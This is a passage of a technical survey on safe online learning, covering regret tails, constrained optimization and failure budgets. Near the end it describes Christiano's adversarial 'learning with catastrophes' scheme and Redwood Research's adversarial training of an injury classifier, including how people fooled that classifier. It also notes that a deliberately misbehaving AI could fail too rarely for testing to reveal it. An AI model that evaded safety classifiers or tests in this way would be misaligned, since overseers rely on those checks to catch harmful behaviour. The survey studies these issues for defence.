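One setting of the algorithm satisfies this bound for every δ at once. Tuning the algorithm for one particular δ gives a smaller bound. The table gives the bounds for ten actions and a million rounds.

| Share of runs that may exceed the bound | Exp3.P, tuned for this share | Exp3-IX, tuned for this share | Exp3-IX, one setting for all |
|---|---|---|---|
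| 1 in 100 | 42,800 | 23,500 | 29,200 |
| 1 in a million | 65,400 | 35,900 | 56,300 |

Making bad runs 10,000 times rarer therefore at most roughly doubles the bound. Neu also ran all three algorithms 50 times on a ten-action problem of a million rounds, in which the worst action in the first half became by far the best in the second. Exp3-IX did much better than Exp3.P, and it coped with the change more reliably than Exp3 over a wide range of settings. In several experiments, however, Exp3-IX picked every action roughly √T times, or about 1,000 times in a million rounds, although nothing in the algorithm forces it to.

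### When the best action has an unlucky start

A bad tail can occur without an adversary or the heavy-tailed losses of the previous section. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied bandits with ordinary random rewards, where each action has a fixed distribution. "Optimized" algorithms reach the classical minimum for expected regret, which is proportional to ln T, including its exact constant. Examples are Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a refinement of UCB. UCB picks the action with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus, which is larger the less often the algorithm has tried that action.

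Fan and Glynn prove that for many kinds of reward, including normally distributed ones, the regret of every optimized algorithm exceeds x with probability roughly 1/x, for x up to a constant fraction of T. ("Roughly" means that the ratio of the logarithms of the probability and 1/x approaches 1.) This is the tail of the Cauchy distribution, cut off at T because regret cannot be larger than that.

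A short integral shows how such a tail can coexist with a tiny average. The mean of a quantity that is never negative is the integral of its tail probability, so

expected regret ≈ 1 + ∫ (1/x) dx from 1 to T = 1 + ln T

Over a million rounds, the mean regret is about 14.8. The probability of a regret above 500,000 is about 2 in a million, and in general the chance of regret proportional to T is of order 1/T. Regrets between 100,000 and a million contribute 2.3 to the mean, as much as regrets between 1 and 10, so a designer who looks only at the mean has very little reason to worry about disasters. Disasters have a much clearer effect on the mean of the squared regret, which is about 2T, or 2 million, under this tail. Minimising expected regret does not control the mean of any higher power of regret.

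Nearly all bad runs happen because the best action gives poor rewards the first few times the learner tries it, and the learner then neglects it. Suppose the best action pays 0.1 on average and the other 0, with random noise of variance 1. An optimized learner tries an action that seems to be worse by 2 only about seven times in a million rounds. So if the best action's first seven rewards average −2 or lower, the learner will rarely try it again. The chance of that is about 1 in 70 million, and many other unlucky starts have the same effect. Because the learner collects only about ln T rewards in T rounds from an action that looks bad, the probability that these rewards mislead it falls only as a power of 1/T. For the learner to overrate the worse action instead, that action's good luck would have to last for a constant fraction of the run, and the probability of that falls exponentially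 with T. Fan and Glynn confirm that in runs with large regret, the learner's estimates for the inferior actions are accurate.

A chance of one in a million may be acceptable, but that figure holds only if the designer's assumptions are right. If KL-UCB assumes that rewards have variance 1 and the true variance is v, the probability of regret proportional to T is about T^(−1/v). Correlation between successive rewards raises this probability similarly, even if the assumed variance is right. The table gives the probability's order of magnitude for a million rounds.

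| True rewards | Chance of regret proportional to T |
|---|---|
| As assumed | 1 in a million |
| Variance 2 instead of 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Variance 4 instead of 1 | 1 in 32 |
| Right variance, correlation 0.5 between successive rewards | 1 in 100 |

Fan and Glynn's simulations of both kinds of error approach the predicted rates over reasonably short runs. With these errors, expected regret, the one quantity the algorithm was designed to optimize, also grows as a power of T instead of ln T.

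Yes-or-no rewards are somewhat safer because there is a limit to how bad a yes-or-no result can be. If the best treatment works 80% of the time and the runner-up 68%, the probability that regret exceeds x falls roughly as x^(−1.41), which is faster than 1/x. If failures cluster, the best treatment might still work 80% of the time overall, but 87.5% of the time after a success and only 50% after a failure. The probability then falls roughly as x^(−0.61), and the chance of a disaster over a million rounds rises from about 3 in a billion to about 1 in 5,000.

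### Paying for a lighter tail

More exploration makes an unlucky start less likely to mislead the learner. Fan and Glynn propose a version of KL-UCB with 1 + b times as much exploration, which changes the tail of the regret distribution from 1/x to 1/x^(1+b) and multiplies expected regret by 1 + b. Doubling the exploration (b = 1) doubles expected regret and lowers the chance of a disaster in a million rounds from about one in a million to about one in a trillion. It also keeps expected regret of order ln T when the true variance is up to twice the assumed one.

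The tail is still a power of x, though. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, prove that this is unavoidable for any algorithm whose expected regret is of order ln T on every problem. They therefore give up that goal and ask only that expected regret stay within order √T, up to logarithms, on the worst problem for each T. This allows a much lighter tail, and it takes only a change to the bonus. For an action that the learner has tried n times, the two bonuses are

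standard: σ × √(η ln T / n)

new: σ × √(η T ln T) / n

where σ describes the size of the noise and η is a tuning parameter. The new bonus is larger by a factor of √(T/n). In a million-round run, that is a factor of 100 after 100 tries and 10 after 10,000 tries, so a few bad rewards cannot make the learner neglect an action. The bonus also shrinks faster as tries accumulate, which lets the learner settle down in time to keep its expected regret low. The probability of regret proportional to T falls from a power of 1/T to about e^(−c√T), where c is a constant. No algorithm with √T expected regret on the worst problem can achieve a faster rate.

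The drawback of the new bonus is many more tries of the worse action. In one example, two actions have average rewards of 0 and 1, the noise has σ = 1, and η = 4. Over a million rounds, an algorithm that discards an action once the data show it to be inferior needs about 220 tries of the worse one with the standard bonus and about 15,000 with the new one.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues tested the change in simulations of 500 rounds, with 5,000 runs for each setting. The two actions had average rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, so always picking the better one would give a total reward of about 400. With the smallest bonus setting, standard UCB averaged 350, and a noticeable share of its runs ended near 100, the expected total from always picking the worse action. UCB with the new bonus averaged 393, with almost no runs near 100. Standard UCB averaged 390 at the best of the four settings tested, so lowering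 the risk did not reduce the average. A badly chosen setting can reduce it, however. In a test with four actions, the new version averaged 371 with the smallest bonus and only 310 with the largest.

A second paper by Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023), works out the whole trade-off between these extremes. If an action is best in one problem but worse than its rival in another, the chance of large regret on the first problem is at least e^(−C × R), where R is expected regret on the second and C is a constant for that pair of problems. The cause is again an unlucky start. A learner with low R gives up quickly on actions that look bad, so only a few misleading rewards are needed to make it give up on a good one. If R is of order ln T, the bound is a power of 1/T.

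Algorithms can achieve any point along this curve. The next table shows the chance that regret exceeds 100,000 in a million-round run on a fixed problem. It ignores logarithms and constants, including constants inside the exponent, so its entries are useful mainly for comparison.

| Growth of expected regret | Horizon known in advance | Horizon unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ln T | 10^−5 | 10^−5 |
| T^(1/4) | 10^−14 | 10^−8 |
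| √T | 10^−434 | 10^−137 |

Accepting even a modest increase in expected regret greatly reduces the chance of very large regret, and knowing the run's length in advance also helps. A learner that isn't given the length starts with a smaller exploration bonus, so early bad luck is more likely to mislead it.

*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) gives the first upper bounds on the regret tail of an optimized algorithm that don't assume a standard family of reward distributions, such as the normal. The bounds cover rewards in a known range and heavy-tailed rewards with a known limit on their extremes. The paper also shows that neither class has the property that forces a tail of exactly 1/x on every problem. In its counterexample, the best action always gives a reward of exactly 1, so it can never have an unlucky start. For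 rewards with finitely many possible values, such as star ratings, the upper bound matches the known lower bound exactly. The tails are still power laws, so optimized algorithms have the same basic weakness outside the standard families.

### Errors that a good run still contains

A high-probability bound limits the same total as an expected bound, so it also fails to rule out rare or early errors. Exp3-IX's bound of 29,200 in 99% of runs allows 29,200 errors, each with a loss of 1, in every one of those runs. Some errors are unavoidable, since even the best possible bound is of order √T, or about 1,000 over a million rounds. As the table of survival chances showed, surviving a whole run requires total risk to go to zero as the horizon grows.

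Lightening the regret tail can increase the number of catastrophes. Suppose that one in every hundred uses of the worse action causes a catastrophe. The learner that tries that action about 15,000 times to avoid a very bad run will cause about 150 catastrophes in a typical run, while the standard learner that tries it 220 times will cause about two. The first learner has the better regret tail because it is less likely to stay with the worse action for the whole run. A lighter tail is the right goal when errors do small harms to many patients, but the extra exploration is the main danger when a single error is ruinous.

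Traps also rule out high-probability guarantees of sublinear regret. Any learner goes to Hell in at least half of its runs in one of the two Heaven or Hell worlds, with regret of nearly T each time. No algorithm can therefore guarantee sublinear regret in even 51% of runs in both worlds.

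## Keeping harm under a separate total

A bank that screens card payments can have an excellent average record and still catch no fraud. *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2024) uses a public dataset in which 492 of 284,807 payments are fraudulent, so a program that approves everything is right 99.8% of the time. The bank could put a price on each missed fraud and add it to the cost of false alarms. Or it could limit missed fraud separately and have the program raise as few false alarms as possible within that limit.

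A learner that must also stay within a safety limit has to control two totals, its regret and the amount by which it has exceeded the limit. The standard model is online convex optimization with constraints. In each round the learner picks an action x, such as a dose or a speed, from a fixed set. The environment then reveals a loss function f and a constraint function g. The action was safe if g(x) is zero or less, and a positive value measures how far it went over the limit. Both functions are convex, and so is the set of actions, meaning it has no holes or dents.

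D is the largest distance between two actions, and G is the steepest slope that f or g can have, so no two actions can differ in loss by more than G × D. If some action is safe, no violation can exceed G × D either. In the examples below, G × D = 1, and a full violation is a violation of 1.

### Whether safe rounds cancel unsafe ones

Suppose a patient may take at most 100 mg of a drug a day, and a learner gives 200 mg on Monday and nothing on Tuesday. In units of 100 mg, g is +1 on Monday and −1 on Tuesday. There are two ways to add this up:

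net violation = (+1) + (−1) = 0

cumulative violation = 1 + 0 = 1

The net figure is the right one if the limit exists because the hospital has only 200 mg to last two days, and in that case the learner did nothing wrong. But if the limit is there because 200 mg in one day damages the liver, skipping Tuesday's dose does not repair Monday's damage. Only cumulative violation, which does not let rounds below the limit offset rounds above it, is suitable for measuring harm that cannot be undone.

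Early work used the net figure. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, objected that strictly safe actions could cancel out unsafe ones, and bounded the sum of squared violations instead. Squaring gives large violations more weight, so ten thousand violations of 0.01 count the same as one violation of 1, whereas a plain sum would count them as 100. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization*, used the plain sum of violations, also to stop safe actions from cancelling out unsafe ones. Papers don't name these totals consistently. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) uses "cumulative constraint violation" for the net figure and "hard constraint violation" for the total that gives no credit for safe actions.

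Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, describes a useful measure between net and cumulative violation, the largest total overspend over any stretch of consecutive rounds. It equals the size of the reserve needed to cover the overspending, like a battery that recharges when consumption is low. If g alternates between −1 and +1 for a million rounds, the net violation is 0, the reserve needed is 1, and the cumulative violation is 500,000.

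### A comparator that no learner can match

The natural comparator is the best fixed action that would have kept total harm within the limit. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that no learner can be sure of matching this action when an opponent influences the constraint. Their proof uses a game with two actions and two kinds of round, in which the learner must keep its long-run average penalty at or below zero.

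| Learner's action | Calm round | Dangerous round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty +1 |
| Cautious | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

The bold action always gives a higher reward. If no more than half the rounds are dangerous, a comparator that always takes the bold action has a total penalty of zero or less, so it stays within the limit and earns a reward of 1 per round.

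The opponent plays dangerous rounds while the learner has been bold more than three quarters of the time. If that share never drops to three quarters, the dangerous rounds never end, and the learner's average penalty stays above 1/2. So the learner must eventually let its share drop to three quarters, say after 1,000 rounds. By then it has earned at most 750 − 250 = 500. The opponent now plays 1,000 calm rounds, in which the learner can earn at most 1,000 more. The learner's total is at most 1,500, but the comparator has earned 2,000 because half the rounds were dangerous. Then the opponent starts again. Mannor and colleagues show that the learner's average reward is repeatedly 7/8 or below when the comparator's is 1, so regret grows linearly.

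The comparator wins by accumulating a penalty of 1,000 in the dangerous rounds and offsetting it in the calm ones. The learner cannot safely do this, because it doesn't know whether any calm rounds will come. Mannor and colleagues also work out the best target a learner can reach with a single constraint, which in this game is an average reward of 1/2 when half the rounds are dangerous.

Later papers mostly avoid the problem by requiring the comparator to be safe in every round. In the game, that comparator may mix the two actions equally, which gives an expected penalty of zero in dangerous rounds. It earns 500 instead of 2,000 over the 2,000 rounds, and a learner can match it. In *Cautious regret minimization*, Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019) proposed a compromise called the K-benchmark, which must stay within the budget over any K consecutive rounds.

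These guarantees usually assume that at least one fixed action is safe in every round. One unusually strict round can rule out most actions for the whole run, and low regret then only means doing about as well as a very cautious action. If no action is always safe, the guarantees do not apply.

### Turning past harm into a growing penalty

Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2012) started this line of work in *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, mainly to save computation rather than for safety. Their constraint is fixed and known in advance, so the learner could avoid all violations by moving to the nearest safe action after every step. But finding that action can take a lot of computation, so they allowed some violation instead. Their algorithm has regret of order √T and net violation of order T^(3/4), which is about 31,600 over a million rounds. A variant that aims for a slightly stricter limit ends with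 no net violation, but its regret rises to order T^(3/4). Jenatton, Huang and Archambeau (2015), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Long-term Constraints*, let the user adjust this trade-off between regret and violation.

Constraints that change from round to round are harder, because the learner sees each one only after it has acted. Several early results relied on Slater's condition, which requires some action to be safe by a fixed margin in every round. According to *CLASP* (2026), a 2022 algorithm by Guo and colleagues achieved √T regret and T^(3/4) cumulative violation for arbitrarily changing constraints. It does not need Slater's condition, but it must solve an optimization problem in every round.

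Sinha and Vaze removed both the heavy computation and most of the violation. Their algorithm adds the harm to the loss after all, but at a weight that grows with the harm done so far. With G × D = 1, each round goes as follows:

1. The learner plays its action and sees f and g.
2. It replaces any negative value of g with zero, so safe rounds earn no credit.
3. It adds the round's violation to a running total V.
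4. It forms a penalised loss, f + w × g, where w = e^(V/(4√T)) / (2√T).
5. It takes a step downhill on the penalised loss and returns to the nearest allowed action if the step has left the set. The steps get shorter as the slopes of past rounds add up.

In a run of a million rounds, the weight w starts at 0.0005, so the first violations have almost no effect on the learner's choices. Harm counts as much as ordinary loss only when w reaches 1, at a V of about 30,400. The weight reaches 2,000 when V is about 60,800.

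The proof compares two regrets. The comparator never violates the constraint, so its penalised loss is just its ordinary loss. The learner's regret on the penalised loss therefore equals its ordinary regret plus all the penalties it has paid, and those penalties add up to at least E − 1, where E = e^(V/(4√T)). A standard bound for step 5 limits the regret on the penalised loss to √T + E/2. (Here both regrets are in units of 2.) Putting these together gives

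E/2 + ordinary regret ≤ √T + 1

Since E is positive, ordinary regret is at most √T + 1. Regret can also be very negative, because a learner that breaks the rules can earn more than a comparator that obeys them. In these units it can earn at most T/2 more, so E is at most roughly T. Because the weight is exponential, V is then at most about 4√T × ln T.

Sinha and Vaze state bounds of 2(√T + 1) for regret and 4√T × ln(2(1 + 2T)) for cumulative violation. Over a million rounds, these are about 2,000 and 60,800. The violation bound is equivalent to a full violation in about 6% of rounds, which is a weak limit if the violations are serious.

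They also ran the algorithm on the card payments, using a small neural network and a constraint that every fraud should get a fraud probability close to 1. The network learned online from a random start and scored 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The running violation grew more and more slowly, although the theorem doesn't cover neural networks, which are not convex.

### How small the violation can be

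Vaze and Sinha (2025), in *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation*, studied a learner that steps downhill on the loss alone and then moves to the nearest action that satisfies every constraint revealed so far. Its violation depends on the shape of the safe regions, and for spheres or boxes aligned with the axes it stays below a constant no matter how long the learner runs. Until recently, most researchers believed that a learner with √T regret must accept violation of order √T in the worst case.

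Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, then showed that this learner's total violation is at most 4 × T^(1/3) when actions have two dimensions, or 400 over a million rounds. A violation means that a new constraint has cut the learner's action off from the region that was still safe. Each cut reduces the region's area or perimeter by an amount that depends on the size of the violation, and both are limited from the start.

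They guessed in that paper that the violation might even stay constant in two dimensions, but a few months later they showed that it does not. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) constructs constraints that force this learner into violation of order T^((d−1)/(2d)), where d is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, that is 32 over a million rounds in two dimensions and 500 in ten. They also report that Sarkar and Sinha proved an upper bound of order √T in any dimension. *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets* (2026) uses another method to reach √T for both regret and violation, with factors that grow with the dimension.

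Much less is known about lower bounds on regret and violation. Sinha and Vaze proved in 2024 that an adversary can force any algorithm to have both regret and violation of order √T over T rounds, but their construction needs the dimension d to be at least T. When d is smaller, the general lower bound on violation is only of order √d, so an algorithm with much smaller violation may exist.

A learner can also accept more regret in exchange for less constraint violation. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) presents an adjustable version of this tradeoff. The table compares one setting of it with the other results over a million rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and dimension factors.

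| Result | Constraints | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues, 2012 | fixed and known | 1,000 | 31,600 (net) |
| Yuan and Lamperski, 2018 | fixed and known | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| Guo and colleagues, 2022 | changing | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| Sinha and Vaze, 2024 | changing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sinha and Vaze, 2025 | changing | 31,600 | 32 |
| Balasundaram and colleagues, 2026, two dimensions | changing | 1,000 | 100 |

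A violation bound of √T allows 1,000 full violations in a million rounds, or a million violations of 0.001 each, which may be harmless. Good results elsewhere can no longer offset harm, but the permitted harm is as large as the permitted regret. If g is the chance of a catastrophe in each round and the limit is zero, cumulative violation is the sum of those chances over the run, so even the 32 in the table is much too high for the learner to survive.

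All of these bounds also assume that the learner finds out exactly how far it went over the limit. Aggarwal gives an example in which it doesn't. The action is a number x between 0 and 1, and the reward equals x. In one world the limit is always 1/2, but the meter that reports the distance to the limit is wrong by 1/2, upward or downward, on a coin flip. In another world the meter is accurate, but the limit itself jumps between 0 and 1 on a coin flip. The learner cannot tell the two worlds apart because the readings look the same in both. In the first world it could have played 1/2 without exceeding the limit, so its regret is 1/2 − x per round. In the second it exceeds the limit by x in half the rounds. The best it can do is play 1/3, which gives an average of 1/6 per round, as regret in the first world or as excess over the limit in the second. Over a million rounds, that adds up to about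 167,000.

So with noisy readings of this kind, regret and cumulative violation cannot both be sublinear. Aggarwal's algorithm keeps regret at order √T, and the reserve needed to cover overspending only slightly above that, because errors in the readings average out when safe rounds can offset unsafe ones. Safe rounds can do this for batteries and budgets, but they cannot offset injuries.

### What zero violation requires

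Some algorithms never exceed the limit. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (2025) gives an algorithm that satisfies a single fixed constraint in every round, with regret of order √T. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) does the same for constraints that change slowly, with regret of order T^(2/3) when the total change is small and fixed. Aggarwal notes that such methods need either exact observations of the constraint or a known action that satisfies it by a margin.

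A constrained MDP has a safety cost as well as a reward. The learner seeks the highest-reward policy whose expected safety cost is at most some limit τ (tau). Before 2021, the standard guarantees allowed both regret and total violation of the limit to grow like the square root of the number of episodes. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that, with high probability, keeps the expected safety cost within the limit in every episode.

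Their learner needs a known policy that is strictly safe, meaning its expected cost c₀ is below τ. It also needs to observe the safety cost of each step. Noise in these observations matters little, because each action's average cost in a given state is fixed and the learner can estimate it from repeated observations. Finally, every episode must start afresh.

After each episode the learner updates its estimates of the rewards, the costs and the effects of actions. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated rewards, as optimistic algorithms do, but it raises the estimated costs too, so an untested action has both a high estimated reward and a high estimated cost. At first the uncertainty is so great that even the known policy looks unsafe. The learner follows it anyway until its estimated cost drops below the midpoint between c₀ and τ. From then on, the learner picks the policy with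 the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most τ. These include policies that mostly copy the known policy and try something new with a small probability. The gap between c₀ and τ allows this exploration.

A narrow gap makes learning very slow. With ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode, and constants and logarithms ignored, a gap of 1 means the regret bound takes about 100 million episodes to drop below the most the learner could lose. A gap of 0.1 raises that to about 10 billion.

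If the learner knows the cost of a strictly safe policy but not the policy itself, Liu and colleagues can only keep total violation below a constant. That constant is about 400 million in the same example, again ignoring constants and logarithms, and it limits net violation, so cautious episodes can cancel dangerous ones. Stradi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, let an adversary choose the losses, though the safety costs come from a fixed distribution. They also satisfy the constraint in every episode when the learner knows a strictly safe policy. When it only knows that one exists, they bound the violation by a constant without letting safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) proves its main result for violations that cancel across episodes, then modifies the algorithm to handle the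 stricter count, which adds up only the positive ones.

A learner with zero violation can still cause harm, because the limit applies to the expected cost. If a crash has a cost of 1 and τ is 0.01, a learner that never violates the constraint may crash in one episode out of 100. The designer cannot set τ to zero, because costs are never negative and the known policy's expected cost must be below τ. If τ is one in a million, which a learner needs for a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 episodes, the gap between τ and the known policy's cost can be no larger than that. The regret bound in the ten-state example is then uninformative until about 10^20 episodes.

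The fresh start matters just as much, because all of the learner's estimates depend on revisiting the same states, which is impossible if a crash ends the run.

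## Capping the number of failures

Other theorists limit the number of failures rather than an expected cost. They give the learner a failure budget, a fixed total number of failures that it may cause, however long it runs. The budget is zero for errors that nobody would accept even once.

### What a cap costs

Nobody can be sure of keeping to a small budget of failures without some kind of warning. Suppose a laboratory has a supply of identical robots and 11 ways to start them, 10 of which destroy the robot. If nothing marks the safe one, the laboratory can only try them in an arbitrary order. It is equally likely to destroy any number of robots from 0 to 10, with an average of 5. A budget of zero has a 1 in 11 chance of being enough, and only a budget of 10 is certain to be enough.

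The laboratory gives up an action for good after its first failure. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) analyse this rule in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* for actions that fail only some of the time. Each unsafe action can fail only once, so the total number of failures never exceeds the number of unsafe actions, however long the learner runs. If 10 of 11 actions each fail in 1% of uses, the learner uses those 10 about 1,000 times in total before dropping them all.

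A no-regret bandit learner cannot permanently drop an action after one failure, because it has to keep returning to every action. The rule works here because the learner is looking for actions that never fail, rather than the best action, and it never drops an action that cannot fail. But it will eventually drop an action that fails once in a million uses, and if every action carries some risk, the learner eventually has none left. Castellano and colleagues therefore also analyse a learner that tolerates failure rates up to some limit. That learner has to see several failures before it can tell that an action is over the limit, and it sometimes drops an acceptable action by mistake.

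Testing beforehand also takes many trials. If a system fails on average once in a million uses, the chance of seeing no failure falls below 5% only after about 3 million trials, so it takes about 3 million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 4.7 million. A system that passes this test may still have only a 37% chance of getting through a million uses without a failure. Showing with the same confidence that this chance is at least 99% takes about 300 million trials without a failure, or 300 times the number of uses.

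### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016, Christiano proposed a way around these numbers, which he called learning with catastrophes. The learner acts in episodes, and each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the learner observed and did. If a real transcript is ever catastrophic, the learner has failed permanently. The learner is scored separately on the probability of a catastrophe and on its total reward if none occurs, so nobody has to decide how much reward a catastrophe is worth. It is compared with the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

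The proposal depends on an oracle that can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic, including transcripts of episodes that never happened. The oracle might be a quality analyst who reads them. There is no time to consult the analyst during a real episode, but the learner can rehearse beforehand. As in Taylor's scheme of harmless tests, the learner makes its worst mistakes where they do no damage. Before every real episode, Christiano's method "hardens" an ordinary online learner as follows:

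1. Search through everything the environment might do, and run the learner against each possibility.
2. If a transcript turns out to be catastrophic, add it to the learner's training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.
3. If none does, start the real episode.

The rehearsal eventually ends because every imagined catastrophe is an error, and a competent learner makes only a limited number of errors. For example, if calling a dangerous reading safe is a catastrophe, the binary-search learner may make all nine of its mistakes in rehearsal and none in real use. In general, Christiano bounds the number of imagined catastrophes by the time the learner needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy plus the number of real episodes.

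Searching for catastrophic transcripts is the hard part, because a 20-step episode in which the environment can respond in ten ways at each step has 10^20 possibilities to check. Christiano instead proposed using an adversary, a second AI system that plays the environment and wins if the transcript is catastrophic. The learner trains on each game it loses, and the real episode starts only after the adversary has failed to win any of a fixed number of games. The hope is that if the adversary cannot cause a catastrophe, the real world cannot either. Christiano saw serious problems with this approach and did not think it could work on its own.

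A human can be the oracle for a weak AI system. A more capable system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to a person, so Christiano would instead use a team of people and AI systems more competent than the learner as the oracle.

The method also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. One critic pointed out that this is false if the environment can do anything and the oracle judges only outcomes, because a meteorite could then cause a catastrophe under every policy. A defender replied that the oracle also sees the learner's actions. In Christiano's definition, a transcript is catastrophic only if the learner made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible. The critic answered that the method then prevents only the catastrophes the learner could have foreseen. This is correct, but the narrower goal is probably better,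 because a learner that had to prevent every catastrophe would spend much of its effort guarding against remote dangers instead of doing its task. The oracle must still decide what the learner could have foreseen, which is difficult.

### The 2022 test on stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested adversarial training on a task where failures were harmless. A language model continued fan fiction by one sentence, and any sentence in which a character was injured counted as a catastrophe. A classifier scored how likely each sentence was to contain an injury, and the system kept generating sentences until one scored low enough. The researchers hired people to write injuries that the classifier would miss, then retrained it on about 19,000 examples from these attacks.

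Even before the attacks, the classifier could reject more than half of the proposed sentences with almost no effect on how human raters judged the quality of the stories. This reduced the rate of injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%, which was near the limit of what the researchers could measure. At that rate, a million sentences would still contain 30 injuries on average, and the chance of none is about one in ten trillion.

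Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. In the final version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues report that the classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious sentences in the test set both before and after the training. The training did make the classifier harder to fool on purpose. The average time to find a sentence that got past it rose from 20 minutes to 44, or from 13 to 26 with a tool that suggested wording changes.

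The researchers had hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never described an injury. They later wrote that they had fallen well short and that their first announcement had been too positive. After publication, one of them took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.1% probability of describing an injury. A reader then found that GPT-3, a larger language model, noticed the injury when told to go through the text step by step. This is weak evidence that GPT-3 is robust, because the attack exploited the classifier's weaknesses, not GPT-3's.

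In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". He thought the definition of an injury had been so broad that the classifier faced many borderline cases. He would now define the catastrophe narrowly and train the system to avoid a wider class of outcomes, which leaves a safety margin. The researchers also came to think that injuries were a poor stand-in for the catastrophes that worry them most. A weak model can let an injury through because it misreads a sentence, whereas hacking a data centre and hiding the evidence takes skill, so a capable system should be able to avoid it easily. They moved on to simpler tasks where a program can check for failures.

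A system that misbehaves deliberately is harder to catch because it could fail too rarely for training to reveal it. A system that fails once in 30 million uses has a 90% chance of passing 3 million trials. At the Cursor feature's 400 million requests a day, it would fail about 13 times daily.

### Budgets that good rounds refill

Bandit theorists have studied budgets for losses that a learner can replenish with later gains. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to test new web pages without ever falling more than 10% below its current revenue. The current page is the default action, and in every round the learner's total expected reward so far must be at least 90% of what the default would have earned.

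Conservative UCB takes the action that UCB proposes only if, on a pessimistic estimate, the total reward would not fall below the limit. Otherwise it plays the default. If the default earns 0.5 a round and the limit rises by 0.45 a round, each default round adds 0.05 to the reserve, and one trial of a worthless action uses up 0.45. Because an untried action might be worthless, the learner plays the default nine times before its first experiment.

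With high probability, the limit holds in every round. For ten alternatives and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound is about 3,200, the same as for ordinary UCB, plus 200 for enforcing the limit. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The simpler plan of building up the whole reserve first would multiply the regret by about 20. The learner needs an acceptable default action to fall back on, but it can learn that action's average reward as it goes.

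This caps the rate of failures, not their number, since the permitted shortfall grows to 50,000 over a million rounds. If the company instead fixed the total shortfall regardless of the horizon, the permitted percentage would shrink in proportion to 1/T, and regret would grow linearly in the worst case. The method is also less reliable when actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends it to MDPs and notes that returning to the default policy may not rebuild the reserve immediately. In MDPs, it is impossible to guarantee never doing worse than the default.

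In the survival bandit problem, the learner starts with a budget B, each reward between −1 and 1 is added to the budget, and the learner must stop when the budget reaches zero. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, give investing and clinical trials as examples, and in a trial an ethics committee might choose B. They prove that no policy has sublinear regret on every problem, because reducing the risk of running out of budget in one problem raises it in another.

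Suppose one action wins 1 with probability 60% and loses 1 otherwise, and another has the reverse odds. With a budget of 10, a player who knows which action is better goes broke with probability (2/3)^10, or 1.7%. A learner who doesn't know can give each action half of the budget and stop using an action once it has lost its half. The bad action is certain to lose its 5, and the good one loses its 5 with probability (2/3)^5, so the chance of ruin is 13%. Riou and colleagues proved that any policy with a lower chance of ruin than this learner's on some problems has a higher one on others. Over a million rounds, the learner's higher chance of ruin reduces expected reward by about 23,000 compared with the informed player's, and this loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

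A learner that splits its budget may abandon a good action after a little bad luck. The best algorithm in the paper therefore splits its budget at first, then explores more freely as the budget grows. With a starting budget of 10 and a million rounds, it first does so when its budget passes about 1,400. Its chance of ruin is almost as low as if it had kept splitting the budget, and if it survives, its average reward approaches that of the best action. It doesn't need a safe action, but at least one action must have some chance of surviving indefinitely. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) lets the user choose how strongly the learner should avoid ruin.

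In both kinds of bandit problem, good results offset bad ones, as they do in a net total of violations, so these budgets are better suited to limiting financial losses than injuries.

### Growing a safe region

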